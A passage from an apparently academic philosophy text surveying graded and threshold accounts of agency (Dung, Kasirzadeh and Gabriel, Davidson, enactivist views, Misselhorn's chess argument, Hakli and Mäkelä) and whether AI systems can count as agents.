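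It is less clear why understanding others should be a step towards acting for reasons oneself. A robot that explores a distant planet alone, choosing its own routes and revising its plans for months, may have no theory of mind, since it has nobody to interpret. On Longin's middle step, it would rank below a simple workshop robot that can tell which spanner a mechanic is reaching for. Longin mentions animal agency as another possible middle step, and the explorer might do better by that standard. But a single row of steps is not enough if there are two different ways of being in the middle.

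### Dung's five dimensions

The most detailed account is the philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), which proposes five dimensions of agency and distinguishes minimal from higher levels on several of them.

A system has *goal-directedness* if there are states that it aims for in many different situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs them. Following Dennett, Dung says that a system aims for something if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. He adds that this depends on real patterns in the behaviour, not only on the interpreter. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and so does a chess program, which we can sometimes predict by supposing it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, since we learn nothing more about it by saying it wants to get sums right.

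More advanced goal-directedness depends on how the system chooses. Suppose a robot with a low battery can turn left, which takes it to a charger nine times out of ten, or right, which does so only five times. Under *habitual control*, it turns left because turning left has worked before and it has stored a high value for that action. Under *goal-directed control*, it represents where each turn is likely to lead and how valuable the charger is. For each turn, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results, then takes the turn with the higher total.

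The two kinds of control differ when the robot detects that the charger no longer works. With goal-directed control, it immediately stops preferring the left, because the outcome has lost its value. With habitual control, it keeps turning left until enough unrewarded turns have lowered the stored value. Psychologists test animals in a similar way. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal presses less before it can learn that pressing no longer brings food it wants.

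*Autonomy* is the ability to function without intentional intervention from outside. A minimally autonomous system can start acting on its own. Dung contrasts animals, which can do this, with ChatGPT, which at the time of writing began to act only when prompted. A highly autonomous system must also rely more on what it has learned and less on what it had from the start. Otherwise, Dung argues, its designer still controls much of what it does. Cats count as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives and their behavior is not stereotyped.

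*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without help. A system has none if it only presents information that a person then acts on. It has a little if it exercises control while a person supervises and corrects it, and a lot if it acts successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring. A computer-controlled character in a video game also has low efficacy, because it affects only a virtual environment.

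*Planning* is measured by how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another. At a minimum, the system must have learned that an outcome can be valuable because of what it makes possible later, as when a chess player gives up a pawn to win a rook. Dung does not count connections of this kind that are wholly hard-wired, so if a spider builds its web by a purely innate routine, the web is not evidence of planning, however many steps it takes. Programs trained by reinforcement learning can qualify, because their training favours total reward over time rather than immediate reward.

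Finally, *intentionality* is the capacity to act for reasons. Dung's standard is higher than Davidson's. He proposes that a system has this capacity if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or revise them. He understands beliefs as organised states that carry information, combine with different motives and change in response to new evidence. To meet Dung's standard, the man who drinks the paint must also have been able to ask himself whether his yen was worth satisfying. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some less sophisticated way.

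None of the five definitions mentions consciousness. Dung leaves it out because it is hard to investigate, and including it would make agency just as hard to judge. He leaves to further research whether anything could in fact score highly on all five without being conscious.

### A profile instead of a score

Dung thinks goal-directedness is more basic than the other dimensions. A robot that moved entirely at random might need no help and might have large effects on its surroundings, but it would not be pursuing a goal. He therefore makes minimal goal-directedness a threshold. A system below it is not an agent and scores zero on the other dimensions. He considers the other four conceptually independent, so a system can score high on any of them and low on the rest.

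Because the dimensions are independent, Dung gives each agent an agency profile instead of a single score. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, rates high on every dimension except efficacy. A cat has far more efficacy but presumably far less capacity to reflect on its reasons. As with the chess program and the dog, each is ahead in some respect, and Dung does not assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two such agents has more agency. He ranks one agent above another overall only if it is ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none.

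Dung also argues that no single dimension can account for everything people use the concept of agency to explain. Goal-directedness explains how a bacterium differs from a grain of sand, but it reveals little about how a bacterium differs from a scrub jay, which Dung gives as an example of a planner. With a profile, we can describe both differences and still say that the grain of sand is not an agent.

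Dung defends the account by listing six virtues. It allows for agents with different origins and agents made of different materials, and it gives agency a role separate from intelligence or sentience. It also respects established usage, yields definite and testable judgements, and is informative. These are good reasons to prefer some multidimensional account to a simple division into agents and non-agents, but they are weaker support for these five dimensions in particular. A sixth dimension would make the profile even more informative, and Dung's list includes no criterion for when to stop adding dimensions.

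His autonomy dimension may need splitting. A video game character that runs all day but never learns meets the minimum for autonomy because it acts without being prompted. A program that learns a great deal but waits for a prompt before each response does not meet that minimum, since learning raises autonomy only in systems that already act unprompted. The scores therefore don't show how much the program learns, which a profile should show.

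Efficacy raises another doubt, because a person who loses the use of her body may not become less of an agent, but only an agent with fewer opportunities. Dung accepts that her agency is diminished. A critic could object that the same reasoning applies to somebody tied to a chair, and most people would think that the rope restricts the exercise of her agency but leaves her capacity for it intact.

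Dung gives everyday impressions of agency less weight than philosophical and scientific usage, citing evidence that superficial features such as appearance strongly affect whether people attribute mental states to machines. This gives him another advantage over Longin, who supports his scale partly by appealing to perceived differences between systems, such as that between a humanoid robot and diagnostic software. The robot may seem more of an agent because it has a human face.

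### Grading agents for governance

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) aim to help regulators and developers decide how much oversight a system needs. They argue that applying the same rules to every AI agent would impose needless burdens in some cases and leave dangerous gaps in others. They compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and arrive at four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They do not require an agent to have anything like human beliefs or desires, because a robot may find its way around a room without them.

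*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide it into six levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At level 0, the system can act only as the person in charge dictates. At level 2, it can carry out a range of tasks, but that person must be ready to take over at any moment. At level 4, it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight at all. They do not think developers should aim for level 5 unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment with human aims is robust.

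*Goal complexity* also has six levels. Something without a goal is at level 0 and is not an agent. An agent at level 1 pursues one goal fairly directly, while an agent at level 3 can break a complex goal into subgoals. At level 4, an agent has to balance and order many subgoals that may each be difficult. At level 5, it can also generate goals without limit and interpret vague instructions. One rough measure of goal complexity is how long people need to complete the tasks that a system can reliably complete.

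*Generality* is the range of domains in which a system can act. It distinguishes an assistant built for one task from a general-purpose agent, even if both need equally little supervision.

*Efficacy* is their most elaborate dimension. It depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on how much that environment matters to human life. A simulated environment is least consequential. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical one it acts on material things directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two factors in a matrix:

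| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observation only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, every step down or to the right adds one level. A step from constrained to intermediate impact therefore counts the same as a step from a simulated to a mediated environment. As a result, a program with complete control of a simulated city and a robot with a few limited movements in a real kitchen are both at level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the values as a first heuristic and say that the weights may need adjusting. Still, they merge different aspects of one dimension into a single number, which Dung declines to do for agency as a whole.

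The account works best when the same model is used in different settings. A medical system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor may use the same model as one that administers treatment through connected devices. If we graded only the model's reasoning, we would miss why the second system needs more oversight. The matrix is less suited to another of their comparisons, between a financial adviser that recommends trades and a program that executes trades worth millions. The adviser acts through people, so its environment is mediated. The trading program acts directly, but it moves no physical objects and its market isn't simulated, so it fits none of the three columns.

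This kind of efficacy is more useful to a regulator than to a philosopher who wants to know what makes something an agent. If somebody moves a robot from a simulator to a hospital, its efficacy rises, although nothing in the robot has changed. The rise is a good reason to inspect the robot more often, but not to say that it has become better at acting.

### What the accounts share with Misselhorn's

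Two accounts can also both use the word "efficacy" and still disagree about a case. For Dung, a chatbot that only produces text has no efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call its environment mediated and could place its efficacy anywhere from level 2 to level 4, depending on how much effect it has through its readers. Dung's measure covers what the chatbot can do itself, while theirs also covers what may happen because of it, which is what a regulator worries about if millions of people follow its advice.

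The meaning of "autonomy" varies even more. Floridi and Sanders use it to mean changing state without a stimulus, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to mean acting without external direction. Neither definition requires the agent to control the factors that determine its behaviour, although Misselhorn's did in the early version that Loh describes. Dung comes closest to that requirement, since he thinks behaviour that a designer has built in remains partly under the designer's control.

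Dung also separates weighing outcomes, planning ahead and reflecting on reasons, which Misselhorn places on a single dimension. She would put a chess program that looks many moves ahead but can't question its aim somewhere in the middle of that dimension, while he would give it a very uneven profile. His dimension of efficacy has no counterpart in her account. She requires an agent to interact with its environment but does not count it as more of an agent if it has a greater effect.

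| Account | What it shares with Misselhorn's dimensions | What it adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Autonomy, as changing state without a stimulus | Makes adaptability a separate condition, relates agency to a level of abstraction and leaves out rationality |
| Abel and colleagues | Being the source of one's actions; pursuing goals, which is part of rationality | A boundary between agent and surroundings; relates every condition to a reference frame |
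| Wallach and Allen | Autonomy; ethical sensitivity, which is close to moral reasoning | Grades only moral agency |
| Longin | Acting for reasons, at the top of the scale | Intermediate steps, such as keeping track of what others are trying to do |
| Dung | Autonomy; goal-directedness, planning and intentionality, which divide up rationality | Efficacy; an agency profile with a threshold at minimal goal-directedness |
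| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, as freedom from external direction; goal complexity, which overlaps with rationality | Generality; efficacy that depends partly on how much the environment matters to people |

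## Accounts that set a fixed requirement for agency

Some philosophers think something must meet a certain condition before we can sensibly ask how much of an agent it is. On this view, it would be misleading to give a low score to something that fails the condition. Similarly, a toddler who pushes chess pieces around a board without following the rules isn't playing chess, so it would be misleading to rate her as a very weak player.

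People who treat agency as a matter of degree can accept a fixed requirement for it in principle, as Dung and Misselhorn do, but not one so demanding that it excludes most of the cases they want to compare.

### Davidson's argument from belief to language

On the standard theory, nothing can act unless it has beliefs, and Davidson thinks nothing has beliefs unless it has language. *Racionalne životinje*, the Bosnian translation of his essay "Rational Animals", discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thinks we would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

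Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she might not know how old the oak is. Nothing seems to settle which of the two the dog believes. We could say that the dog has a belief about *that tree*, without specifying how it thinks of the tree, but it would still have to think of the tree in some way. Davidson argues that to think of it as a tree, the dog would need general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn.

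He concedes that there is no fixed list of such beliefs. But a belief gets its content from its place in a web of other beliefs, most of which must be true and fit together logically, so he thinks that having beliefs requires some rationality. People are often irrational, but a creature whose supposed beliefs had no logical connections would have no beliefs at all.

Davidson thinks the web of beliefs makes thought without language unlikely but doesn't rule it out. His main argument is therefore that a creature needs the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and needs language to have that concept.

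Davidson supports the first step with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he merely stopped believing the coin was there, he would not be surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and that is a belief about a belief. He thinks that any creature with beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind.

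For the second step, he argues that the concept of belief includes the idea of an objective world, which may differ from how one takes it to be. He thinks creatures get this idea by communicating about things they both respond to. Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can notice that this response doesn't fit, and the two might develop a signal for such errors. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but nothing would give it the idea of having made a mistake. Davidson admits he doesn't know how to prove that communication is the only source of the idea of an objective world.

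He also answers the objection that we predict dogs' behaviour very well by crediting them with beliefs. He replies that someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to say that it wants to destroy the plane. That person would be justified in saying so but would be wrong, because the desire was that of the people who built the missile, and the missile's behaviour is far too limited to be that of a thinking creature.

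### Surprise without words

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "the concept of belief". Roskies (2015) argues in *Davidson on Believers* that the phrase can mean several things and that no single meaning makes both of Davidson's steps true.

In a demanding sense, a child has the concept of belief once she understands that other people can have false beliefs. On the classic tests, children reach this stage at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already talk about what they think and want, so they seem to have beliefs before they have the concept. If so, having beliefs doesn't require the concept. Some later experiments suggest instead that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak, and in that case the concept doesn't require language.

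In a weaker sense, which fits the coin example better, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that things may not be as it took them to be. Roskies cites experiments in which five-month-old infants watched a psychologist put a toy behind a screen and then add a second. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Non-human primates also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies concludes that surprise, and with it the concept of belief in this sense, doesn't depend on language.

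Davidson could reply that looking longer is not surprise in his sense. A thermostat registers a gap between its setting and the room's temperature without having a view about its own earlier state, and an infant might register a missing toy similarly. The reply is fair, but it weakens his position, because surprise was the only sign of belief he offered that doesn't involve speech.

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) report results that are harder to explain away. They gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The animals kept their initial belief when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. The results suggest that the chimpanzees represented and weighed the evidence. An animal that does this seems to treat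 its first belief as something that could be wrong, which Davidson thought only speakers could do.

Even if Davidson is right about belief, language makes a poor starting point for a scale of agency. The dog at the oak would score zero, the same as the tree, although it is clearly doing something. A defender of degrees would do better to treat language as the mark of a higher grade. Davidson's web could even be a dimension of the scale, since a web without a fixed list of members can be denser or thinner. He allows for borderline cases, though he thinks there is a large difference between having some beliefs and having none. The teaching slides *Davidson’s Challenge* quote his 1999 remark about what lies between mindless nature and thought: "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". Graded accounts try to supply that description. But by moving language up the scale, they lose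 Davidson's simple answer to what makes something an action, because they have to say what guides the dog if it has no beliefs.

### What a bacterium does for itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from much simpler creatures. Their clearest case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. They belong to the enactive school in cognitive science, which explains the mind by starting from the living body. They say an agent defines its own individuality, is the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulates that interaction according to its own norms.

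*Individuality* means that the system itself, rather than an observer, determines its boundary. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, point out that a scientist can study part of a bacterium, the whole bacterium or the entire Petri dish. But only the bacterium makes its own boundary. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane, which holds those reactions together. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots usually count as single things for similar reasons, or simply because their parts hold together.

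*Interactional asymmetry* is the condition that the system is the active source of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues don't define this by energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They describe the agent and its surroundings as two systems that affect each other. If S is the state of the bacterium, E the state of its surroundings and Q the set of conditions on their interaction, then:

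dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

These equations are symmetrical, since the change on each side depends on both. A third equation, which holds only for a limited time, adds the asymmetry:

Δp = H(S)

Here p stands for some of the conditions in Q. The equation means that the bacterium's own state changes how it interacts with its surroundings. Its internal chemistry alters how often its flagella, the threads that propel it, reverse their rotation, and this affects how much sugar it meets next. The bacterium responds only to whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, and has no information about its position or direction.

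The same equation distinguishes a diver from someone who falls off the cliff beside her. Gravity governs both in the air, but the diver's muscles took her from standing to falling.

*Normativity* means that the interaction can go well or badly for the system itself. The bacterium will fall apart if it fails to find the sugar it needs to keep producing itself, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they are not actions, because no norm of hers applies to them.

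Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Defines its own individuality? | Active source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
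| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply to particular interactions. The kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother, but it is not the agent of its own warming.

The bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to exist, so its need for sugar comes from what it is. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger when its battery is low behaves rather like the bacterium, but if it misses the charger it only stops, and its owner can start it again a month later. Its need for power matters mainly to the people who use it.

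This seems to me the best reason for a fixed requirement, because it explains why an outcome can matter to one system and not to another. The condition also allows degrees above the minimum. Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from protocells, which are simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

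But a defender of degrees who accepted this condition would have to deny agency to the robot vacuum and probably every other machine Misselhorn wants to place on her scale. The condition also fits some human action awkwardly, since reading *Anna Karenina* doesn't keep anyone alive. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that a network of habits or social practices may sustain itself as a metabolism does, and that such networks have their own norms. This would cover reading a novel, but it makes the requirement less biological. They accept that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, so an artificial system could qualify if its processes sustained one another in the right way.

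### Flocks, ant colonies and countries

Stapleton and Froese apply the three conditions to groups, in a chapter for Misselhorn's edited volume on collective agency. They define a collective agent as a system that consists of agents and is also an agent itself. A network of cooperating programs meets neither part of this definition, because neither the programs nor the network makes itself into an individual or acts to keep itself in existence.

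A flock of birds is a harder case. In a well-known simulation, each bird follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of its neighbours, and stay near the centre of the flock. The result looks like the movement of one large animal. Stapleton and Froese can't rule out that a flock is an individual, and they think it probably is the source of its own movement. But it fails the normativity requirement, because it exists only as long as the birds follow the rules and so has no way to notice that it is in danger of breaking up and act to prevent it.

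This argument may be too quick. Birds can obey the same rules at different distances, so a flock could draw closer together when a hawk appears without ceasing to be a flock. But the birds might do this only because each is safer in the middle, and then the norm would still belong to the individual birds.

Colonies of ants, bees and termites are better candidates for collective agency. Their members can't survive alone. They recognise one another by chemical markers, guard the entrances and sacrifice themselves when intruders attack. The insects' behaviour affects the colony's temperature and food supply, which in turn affect their behaviour, and this feedback keeps both within the range the colony needs. Stapleton and Froese think such a colony may well be a collective agent, though a less unified one than an animal. When an ant colony moves to a new nest, for instance, the move consists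 only of each ant walking there.

The human body is clearly an agent, but its cells may not be, because the body controls them so tightly that it can make some of them destroy themselves. Stapleton and Froese suggest that a cell may still be an agent in its own small surroundings, with the rest of the body as a restrictive environment. Human institutions control their members less tightly. A country outlasts its founders, deals with other countries and has norms of its own, so it may qualify as an agent, but it is far from being an organism. Stapleton and Froese welcome this, because a country that treated its citizens as a colony treats its ants would leave them little freedom.

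Stapleton and Froese deny that agency is all-or-nothing because of these cases. A lizard that plays dead lets the cat control the interaction for a while but remains an agent. A climbing plant hardly seems to act until we watch sped-up footage of it. Stapleton and Froese conclude that both groups and their members can have more or less individuality, asymmetry and normativity. This turns the three enactive conditions into further dimensions of agency, so the account is closer to Dung's agency profile than to a simple test for agents.

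### What is up to an agent

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, draws on the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat before long, and its body and surroundings limit what it can eat, but it can still settle when to eat, which way to go and whether to hurry. An agent must at least settle *how* it does what it does, and people can also settle more of *what* they do.

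Van Lier wants a narrower sense of "agent" than she finds in Floridi and Sanders, who seem to her to include anything that changes its surroundings, even an earthquake. This is unfair to them, since they add their three conditions to exclude the earthquake. She also considers a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and directs a robot to run them. Her condition, unlike theirs, raises the question of whether it is up to the laboratory which experiment comes next, or whether somebody has merely automated more of the scientist's work. She leaves this open and suggests that such systems may be autonomous to a degree.

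Van Lier borrows the term "indeterminate determinability" from the philosopher Edmund Husserl to explain what it takes to settle something. An agent has stable patterns of behaviour, which depend on what kind of thing it is, its history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from them. If we know somebody well, we can usually tell how she will take bad news, though she may surprise us.

Language models seem to fit this description. They choose words by calculating probabilities, usually with a random element. Van Lier asks whether that is enough, or whether a model must also be able to stay silent or start something without a prompt.

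The random element in a model's choice of words can't be what matters for agency, since chance doesn't make behaviour the system's own. An engineer can also switch it off, so that the model always picks the most probable word, and it would be strange if that turned an agent into a tool.

Steward goes further than van Lier and thinks agency is incompatible with determinism, because an agent could always have done otherwise. Van Lier avoids this commitment by saying it makes sense to call something an agent if things appear to be up to it. But things can appear to be up to a remote-controlled vacuum cleaner when its operator is out of sight.

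A defender of degrees could easily put the "up to" condition at the bottom of the scale, since a creature can settle more or less of what it does. Steward's version has a serious drawback, because it makes agency incompatible with determinism, so a discovery in physics could show that nobody has ever acted. Dropping the claim about determinism would give the defender a condition that is easy to accept but explains little. Saying that something is up to the dog would then just mean that the dog is the source of its own behaviour, and we would still need an account of what that requires.

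### Why current AI might not qualify

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, apply requirements of this kind to AI. They too contrast machines with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency or autonomy because people set the systems' objectives in advance, and because the systems can't authentically shape their engagement with the world or critically reflect on themselves.

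The argument about objectives conflates a goal with the means of reaching it. An AI agent asked to repair a program in 2026 gets its task from outside, but it chooses which files to read, tries a fix, runs tests and drops the fix if they fail. Nobody specified those steps in advance. If the objection is only that the task came from somebody else, it would also apply to a translator whose client picked the book. Formosa and colleagues would say that the translator has her own aims behind the job, such as earning a living, while the machine has only what its programming and training gave it. Whether a goal is disqualified because it was designed is a separate question. But "pre-programmed" is a poor description of a modern system's goals, because developers shape them by training, not by writing them down, and the system may end up pursuing something they never wanted.

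A scale of agency could require, as a minimum, that a system have goals it was not simply given. Many machines would fall below that minimum, and we could not use the scale to distinguish the program-repairing agent from a pocket calculator.

The claim that AI can't shape its engagement with the world has held up less well. Formosa and colleagues had in mind language models such as ChatGPT, which waited for prompts and did not learn from experience as it happened. Some systems in 2026 write tools for themselves, keep notes and use both in later work, so they change the conditions under which they act. It is less clear that they learn, because the underlying model's numerical parameters usually stay fixed while it works. Whether they learn depends on the level of abstraction, as it does for the matchbox machine Menace. Formosa and colleagues borrow Floridi and Sanders's three conditions for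 agency but not their levels of abstraction.

They could stress "authentically". A failed repair does not threaten the AI agent the way a lack of sugar threatens the bacterium, so the system has nothing of its own at stake. This point is serious, but it repeats the enactive condition and raises the same problem for anyone who wants to place machines on the scale. If shaping one's engagement only means changing the conditions of one's later behaviour, a defender of degrees can accept it as a minimum and exclude little beyond the simplest devices.

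Critical reflection can't be a minimum requirement for agency, because the bacterium has none. Formosa and colleagues require it only for full autonomy, and they place autonomy on a spectrum. A self-driving car has more autonomy than a remote-controlled one and much less than a mature person, who can examine and revise her values. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed on them and they can't question.

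AI systems in 2026 can question their values in one sense, since they criticise their own drafts and, when asked, produce objections to the principles behind their training. But they usually can't revise those principles as a result, because that would take further training, which people control. Formosa and colleagues would add that producing an objection is not the same as taking it seriously. Even if they are right, this only rules out the highest degree of agency, since a person who has never questioned what her parents taught her is still acting when she posts a letter.

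## Can a designed system initiate its own behaviour?

A blunter objection to artificial agency than Formosa and colleagues' is that machines don't decide anything, because their programmers have already made the decisions.

The philosopher Susan Wolf raised this objection with an imaginary robot, in a passage that *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes. The robot may choose its actions, perhaps after something that looks like reasoning, but it chooses as it does only because of its programming. Wolf therefore regards it as a vehicle for its programmer's plans. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, calls the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She adds that systems which learn from data are also products of engineering.

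The objection could be about a machine's particular actions or about its aims. A critic might think that programmers choose a machine's actions much as the maker of a music box chooses every note by placing the pins. Or the critic might accept that programmers don't choose the actions, and claim only that they choose what the machine tries to achieve and how it goes about it. Misselhorn has a good reply to the claim about actions, but it is weaker against the claim about aims.

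### The argument from chess

Misselhorn bases her reply on programs that play chess:

1. A chess program plays far better than the people who wrote it, who would have no chance against a world champion.
2. Its makers can therefore neither predict nor dictate the move it will choose in a particular position.
3. So the decision in that position is the program's and not theirs.

The first step supports the second because a program whose makers picked its moves would play only as well as they do. Misselhorn adds that playing against a program would have little point if we didn't credit it with some qualities of an agent. This argument is less convincing, since people also enjoy hitting tennis balls against a wall.

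Programs that play the board game Go strengthen the second step. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat some of the world's best players after learning from games between people, so a critic could credit its good moves to those people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. MuZero then learned several board games without being taught the rules.

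With each new program, people contributed less to how it played but almost as much as before to what it was trying to achieve. DeepMind's engineers decided that the programs would learn Go, that the aim was to win, and how the learning would work. MuZero had to discover which moves were good, but it did not start playing Go out of any interest in the game.

The makers of a chess program can predict its moves by running a copy. If the program has no random element, a copy given the same position and computing time will choose the same move. This doesn't really help the critic, because the makers learn the move only by letting the copy work it out, and they still haven't chosen it themselves.

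### Unpredictable things that decide nothing

The third step is the weak one. A lottery machine tumbles numbered balls and lets a few drop. Its builders can neither predict nor dictate which balls come out, yet the machine doesn't decide who wins, and neither does anybody else. So even if the programmers did not decide on a move, it doesn't follow that the program did.

Misselhorn might answer that the lottery machine fails because its results are a matter of chance, whereas a chess program calculates. But a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is just as unpredictable, even though it involves no chance and doesn't decide where to swing. It obeys simple laws of motion, but a tiny difference in how it starts soon leads to a very different swing, so nobody can predict its path for long.

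Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can't predict or control what it does. He concludes that a device's unpredictability relieves the user of responsibility only if it comes from some significant form of agency in the device. If he is right, we can't use a device's unpredictability to show that it has agency.

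An agent can be predictable. A man whose friends know he will order the soup still orders it himself. Similarly, a chess program is as much the source of a move everyone expects, such as taking an undefended queen, as of a move that baffles its makers.

### Does having a goal repair the argument?

Misselhorn calls the chess program an agent partly because it is unpredictable and partly because its behaviour is directed at a goal and suited to reaching it. The second condition excludes the lottery machine and the pendulum. If we put a bishop where it protects the queen, the program may leave the queen alone, and we can explain the change by saying that the program is trying to win. If we nudge the pendulum, it swings differently, but the new swing doesn't serve any purpose better than the old one.

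A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers far better than its makers, who usually couldn't say in advance what the answer will be, and everything it does is suited to getting the answer right. But this doesn't mean that it decides what the product is. Dung's test for goal-directedness already excludes calculators, and Misselhorn's description of the chess program suggests another difference. The program works out which moves the rules allow and then which of them is most promising, while a calculator follows a procedure to a result without comparing alternatives.

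The argument is better if it rests on this difference. The program compares alternatives in light of a goal, and nobody made the comparison for it in advance. Its unpredictability is then only evidence that its makers did not choose the move, and no longer has to establish that the program is an agent.

This is enough to answer the critic who thinks of the program as a music box, but not the critic who says that the goal of winning belongs to the programmers. Misselhorn could reply that people also make decisions in pursuit of someone else's goal, as a translator does when a client has picked the book. But the translator can turn the client away, while the chess program can't refuse to play for a win. Misselhorn's early account of self-origination required the source of an action to have some control over what moves it to act, and the chess program has little such control.

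### Software and the laws of nature

Misselhorn concedes that her point about prediction concerns what people can know. The software determines what the program does, even if nobody can foresee it. She replies that people in a deterministic world would be in the same position, since nobody could yet predict what they would do, and she would still count them as agents.

The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a program can't be an agent because its software determines its moves. It also shows that unpredictability matters little to agency. If neuroscientists learned to predict a week ahead that a woman would walk to the library on Tuesday, she would still be the source of her walk.

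How autonomous a machine seems to us may depend on how well we understand it. Bryson reports a 2024 pilot study in which researchers made a humanoid robot's workings more transparent to some participants. These participants understood the robot better, considered it less autonomous and felt more strongly that people were in control. A pilot study can't settle much, but this one gives us some reason not to infer autonomy from the feeling that a machine has surprised us.

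Wolf could also object that somebody intended the program to win, whereas nobody intended the woman to go to the library, because the laws of nature have no plans. To assess this objection, we have to ask whether it matters how an agent came to have its aims.

### The argument from history

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still lack the autonomy needed for responsibility, because engineers gave it those capacities.

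Hakli and Mäkelä had already set out the argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Critics of artificial agency usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting, for the sake of argument, that robots have all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values.

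Their argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of two colleagues. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working long hours, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as fully as Ann does. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in their histories.

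Mele explains the difference through compulsion. On his account, an agent does not authentically have a compelled value or desire unless she arranged the compulsion herself. A value or desire is compelled only if she cannot shed it, meaning that her psychology prevents her from bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. It can be compelled even if it overrides no earlier values. For example, Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable desires already in place, and he counts these desires as compelled.

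Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like the devil's creation. In their view, learning doesn't change this, because a robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function, a rule that scores how well the robot is doing. They treat this function as a pro-attitude that engineers supplied, that guides everything the robot learns and that the robot can't give up. By contrast, they imagine a mercenary who took his values from a tyrannical father, becomes uneasy after years of killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can imagine this story about a robot.

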